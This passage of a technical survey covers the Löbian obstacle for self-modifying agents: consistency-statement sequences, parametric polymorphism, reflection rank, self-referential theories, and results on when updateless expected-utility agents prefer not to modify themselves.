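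Fallenstein notes that the construction doesn't depend on set theory, because ψ(n) can again refer to U0 itself. Anyone who accepts that PA stays consistent after adding any finite number of these consistency statements, one after another, can then accept that U0 is consistent.

### What the trust covers

Each Un proves the trust schema for U(n+1), restricted to Π1 formulas, because Un proves that U(n+1) is consistent and that any consistent theory containing PA has only true Π1 theorems.

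This is enough for an agent n whose goal is to keep a valve from ever opening. Its successor, agent n+1, acts only on proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, the valve never opens". If a finite calculation can settle whether the successor takes the action, the statement is Π1. Agent n can therefore accept any statement of this kind that agent n+1 proves, without seeing the proof in advance.

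If the agents in the button story use these theories, they can't all wait, because a sound theory never proves that a later agent will press the button when none does.

The theories still get weaker along the line, because Un proves everything that U(n+1) proves and also Con(U(n+1)), which U(n+1) cannot prove. Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited, using the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. This ordinal cannot increase along the line, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that every Un has the same ordinal as PA. This is correct for the most common definition, which uses the lengths of the well-orderings that a theory can prove to be well-orderings. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* points out that adding true sentences from a class that includes all arithmetical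 sentences leaves this ordinal unchanged, and each Un adds only one such sentence to PA. The measure is therefore too coarse to detect the weakening.

### Comparing discounted sums

Fallenstein and Soares use the same sequence for agents that care about more than prohibitions. At each future step t, an action brings some expected utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γₜ. These factors have a finite sum c. The agent takes a proposed action only if it has a proof that the action's total discounted utility is at least as high as the fallback action's.

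The two totals are infinite sums, so a finite calculation can't in general give their exact values. Fallenstein and Soares therefore rewrite the comparison. For all numbers T and T′:

(discounted utility of the action up to step T) + (sum of the discount factors after step T) ≥ (discounted utility of the fallback up to step T′)

The left side overestimates the action's total because it uses a utility of 1 at every step after T. The right side underestimates the fallback's total because it uses a utility of 0 at every step after T′. If the action's total is at least as high as the fallback's, then every overestimate is at least as high as every underestimate. Both estimates approach the true totals as T and T′ increase, so if the inequality holds for every T and T′, the action's total is at least as high as the fallback's.

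If the utilities, the discount factors and c are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation settles the inequality for any particular T and T′, because the sum of the factors after step T is c minus the sum of those up to T. The rewritten comparison is therefore Π1, and Un can trust U(n+1)'s proofs of such comparisons.

Suppose, for example, that the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The proposed action never brings any utility, while the fallback brings 1 at every step from the fourth onward. After five steps the fallback has earned 1/16 + 1/32, or 3/32. The action has earned nothing by then and can earn at most 1/32 afterward. The claim that the action is at least as good therefore fails a finite check, so no consistent theory containing PA proves it.

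Fallenstein and Soares state that this leads to a result like their earlier one about justifying a successor, but they leave out the details.

They also describe a difficulty for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose fallback is to keep running unchanged. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine needs an upper limit on how well it would do unchanged. If its theory were inconsistent, every proposed action would have a valid proof, so with lucky suggestions the unchanged machine might act optimally. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

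### A constant that stands for any number

In the sequences above, each agent reasons in a different theory from its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also describes an approach called parametric polymorphism, in which every agent can use the same theory.

Let K be PA with a new constant κ, which may stand for any ordinary number, and the following axiom for each formula φ(x, κ):

if κ > 0, then for every x, Prov_K(φ(x, κ)) → φ(x, κ − 1)

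K thus trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one. Induction shows that all of K's theorems are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for:

1. If κ is 0, the "if" part of each new axiom is false, so the axioms are true.
2. Suppose that all of K's theorems are true when κ is k, and now let κ be k + 1. If K proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, k) is true. Since k is κ − 1, this is what the axiom requires.

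An agent that reasons in K looks for proofs that an action is safe for κ steps. Suppose it wants to build a successor that reasons in K and applies the same standard. The agent proves that building the successor is safe for the current step. At the next step, the successor will act only if K proves that its action is safe for κ steps from then on. By the axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps, so building the successor is safe for κ steps in total. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore justify its successor, and the successor can justify another in the same way.

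"Safe for κ steps" is a weaker guarantee than permanent safety, and κ has no meaning outside the theory, but an outside observer can still conclude that any plan K proves safe for κ steps is safe forever. If the plan led to disaster at step 1,000, then "safe for κ steps" would be false when κ is 1,000, and K would not prove it. This inference does not generally work inside K, because K's theorems that don't mention κ are exactly the theorems of PA. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a proof in K turns it into a proof in PA, because the "if" part of each new axiom becomes 0 > 0, which PA refutes.

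K avoids Löb's theorem because its trust depends on the condition κ > 0. It proves "if κ > 0, then K is consistent" but does not prove that κ > 0. If κ > 0 were one of its axioms, K would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent.

The case where κ is 0 also prevents endless deferral. Suppose an agent may leave the button alone only if K proves that a later agent will press it within κ steps. When κ is 0, no steps are left, so this claim is false and K therefore cannot prove it. The agent then presses the button immediately.

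### How far trust can descend

Without such a condition, an endless line can have trust for Π1 theorems, as the sound consistency sequence shows. But a computable line of sound theories cannot have it for Σ2 theorems, because the proof with the button uses no trust stronger than that.

Σ1 trust, which is equivalent to Π2 trust, lies between these. An agent with this trust can accept a successor's proof that a job will eventually get done. Pakhomov and Walsh built an endless computable line with Σ1 trust, but its theories include a false Σ2 claim. A change to Fallenstein's construction gives a line in which every theory is fully sound.

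Let χ(n) be the statement "if n encodes a ZFC proof of a Σ1 sentence, then that sentence is true". Let Vn be PA plus the axiom "if χ(n), then V(n+1) is Σ1-sound". If ZFC is Σ1-sound, each χ(n) is a true Σ1 statement, so PA proves it. Each Vn therefore proves that V(n+1) is Σ1-sound. The proof that the theories are sound resembles Fallenstein's:

1. Reason in ZFC and assume that ZFC is not Σ1-sound. Then χ(n) is false for some n, so the extra axiom of Vn is true and Vn is sound. The extra axiom of V(n−1) is then true as well, and so on back to V0. So ZFC proves that if V0 is not Σ1-sound, then ZFC is.
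2. Now suppose that V0 really does prove a false Σ1 sentence σ. The theory ZFC + ¬σ proves that V0 is not Σ1-sound, and therefore that ZFC is.
3. ZFC + ¬σ can then conclude that ZFC does not prove the false sentence σ, which means that ZFC + ¬σ is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC + ¬σ is inconsistent, so ZFC proves σ. This contradicts the assumption that ZFC is Σ1-sound.
4. So V0 is Σ1-sound. Its theorem that V1 is Σ1-sound is a Π2 statement, so it is true. The same argument applies to V2, V3 and so on. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and every Vn is sound.

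For Σ2 trust, the corresponding condition would be "if n encodes a ZFC proof of a Σ2 sentence, then that sentence is true". This is a Σ2 statement, and PA does not prove every true Σ2 statement, so the theories could not prove their own conditions. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem shows that no other construction would work either.

| Theorems of the next theory that each theory trusts | Endless computable line of sound theories? |
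|---|---|
| Π1 | yes, such as U0, U1, U2, ... |
| Σ1, or equivalently Π2 | yes, such as V0, V1, V2, ... |
| Σ2, or equivalently Π3 | no |
| all arithmetical theorems | no |

Pakhomov and Walsh showed that, for theories about sets of numbers, Π¹₁ trust cannot descend forever, even in a line that no program can compute. So each Π¹₁-sound theory that contains the base theory ACA₀ has an ordinal, called its reflection rank, that measures how far such trust can descend from it. For example, if an agent's theory has rank 5, at most five successors can follow.

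Pakhomov and Walsh prove that for theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, the reflection rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. Proof theorists had been calculating these ordinals for other reasons, and the result gives the ordinals a direct meaning in terms of trust. In *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, Walsh extends the ban on endless descent to some theories whose axioms no machine can list. The proof uses ordinals instead of the second incompleteness theorem.

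### Theories that refer to their own truth

Another approach replaces truth with a weaker notion. In 2013 Nik Weaver proposed adding to PA an "assertible" predicate, which applies roughly to the sentences one is entitled to assert. The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver described this as a system that effectively verifies its own soundness, and used it to address puzzles about agents that may act only when they can prove that certain conditions hold.

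This verification does not give an agent the trust schema. If the theory also proved "if A is assertible, then A" for every sentence A, it would prove the trust schema for itself, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. The theory can't prove even that 0 = 1 is not assertible, since it would then prove its own consistency. So an agent can conclude that its successor's theorems are assertible, but it needs a further reason to expect the promised actions to happen.

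A theory can also state that its own theorems are true, as long as it doesn't contain too much other information about itself. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, considers families of theories and adds an operator to the language of arithmetic for each theory in a family. The operator means "this theory proves ...". The family is true if all its axioms hold when the numbers are the ordinary ones and each operator refers to what its theory actually proves. A theory states its own truth if it has the axiom "if this theory proves A, then A" for every sentence A. It states its own code if it identifies a specific program that lists its theorems.

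Given some mild further axioms, a theory that states both its own truth and its own code is not true. Once the theory states its code, "I prove A" becomes an arithmetical statement about a particular program. The axioms about truth then amount to the trust schema for the theory itself, which Löb's theorem rules out.

A true theory can state either one alone. Timothy Carlson proved a conjecture of William Reinhardt that a true theory can state its own truth and also that it has some code, without saying which. Alexander had shown earlier that a true theory can state its exact code if it does not state its truth. The 2020 paper extends both results to families of theories, arranged in an order that has no endless descent:

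- In one kind of family, every theory states the exact codes of all the theories, including its own, but states the truth only of those below it.
- In the other kind, every theory states its own truth as well as the truth of those below it. It states exact codes only for those below it, and states that every theory has some code.

The theories in a family of the second kind trust themselves, but this isn't enough for a self-improving agent. To build a successor, the agent has to write a specific program. It could apply its self-trust to that program only if it knew that the program proves the same theorems as its own theory, and then it would know its own code.

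Alexander also found that both kinds of family exist for some orders that do have an endless descent, though the proof doesn't construct such an order. If there were none, arithmetic with a truth predicate could define which computably listable orders have no endless descent, which is known to be impossible. In the first kind of family, no arithmetical formula can define an endless descent in such an order, so a line of agents could not follow one by computation. These theories therefore don't conflict with the theorem about the button. Alexander also shows that the exceptions disappear if the theories can also refer to computable ordinals and prove some basic facts about them.

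### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would rather not modify itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it calculates expected utility from its original beliefs.

The simplest result concerns a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one. Following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they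 want an agent to be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what it will do.

An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button on two occasions. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, pressing red now has the higher expected payoff. The agent might want to modify itself to guarantee that it presses green both times.

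The main theorem therefore assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification fixes just one response elsewhere, which cannot itself be a self-modification. The proof shows that a self-modifying action is never better than the best ordinary one:

1. By a fairness assumption, the self-modifying action is worth as much as an outwardly identical ordinary action, given that the agent makes the fixed response anyway.
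2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any response elsewhere.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if it knows only that its other response will be the one from the best combination, without knowing which response that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. By a coordination assumption, the agent is certain that the response UDT 1.0 recommends is the one from the best combination.
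5. The agent is also certain that it follows UDT 1.0. So it already expects to make that response, and the best ordinary action is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one.

The assumption in step 3 largely takes the place of the trust schema used for agents that act on proofs. Demski and colleagues admit it is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, and they do not show how to provide these. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

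The theorem shows that the agent is content with its decision procedure, not that its expectations are correct. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs could meet the assumptions and keep a procedure that serves it poorly. Demski and colleagues note that an agent never observes all the consequences of a modification that permanently changes it at any finite time, so experience may not help with such modifications. An observer waiting for a search that never ends is in a similar position.

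A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in step 3. If the agent's estimate in that step is too low by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. If the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results, its average preference for self-modification tends to zero, under further assumptions about its learning and environment. Some of the assumptions about the environment are unnecessary if the agent commits to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, but increasingly rarely.

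An average that tends to zero still allows occasional large errors. An agent that strongly preferred to modify itself at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would meet this standard, although one irreversible modification could cause a disaster. The paper also assumes that the agent and its modified successor share one system of beliefs. It leaves open the case of a successor with its own beliefs, but suggests that a method from Demski's September 2025 manuscript *Communication & Trust* might help.
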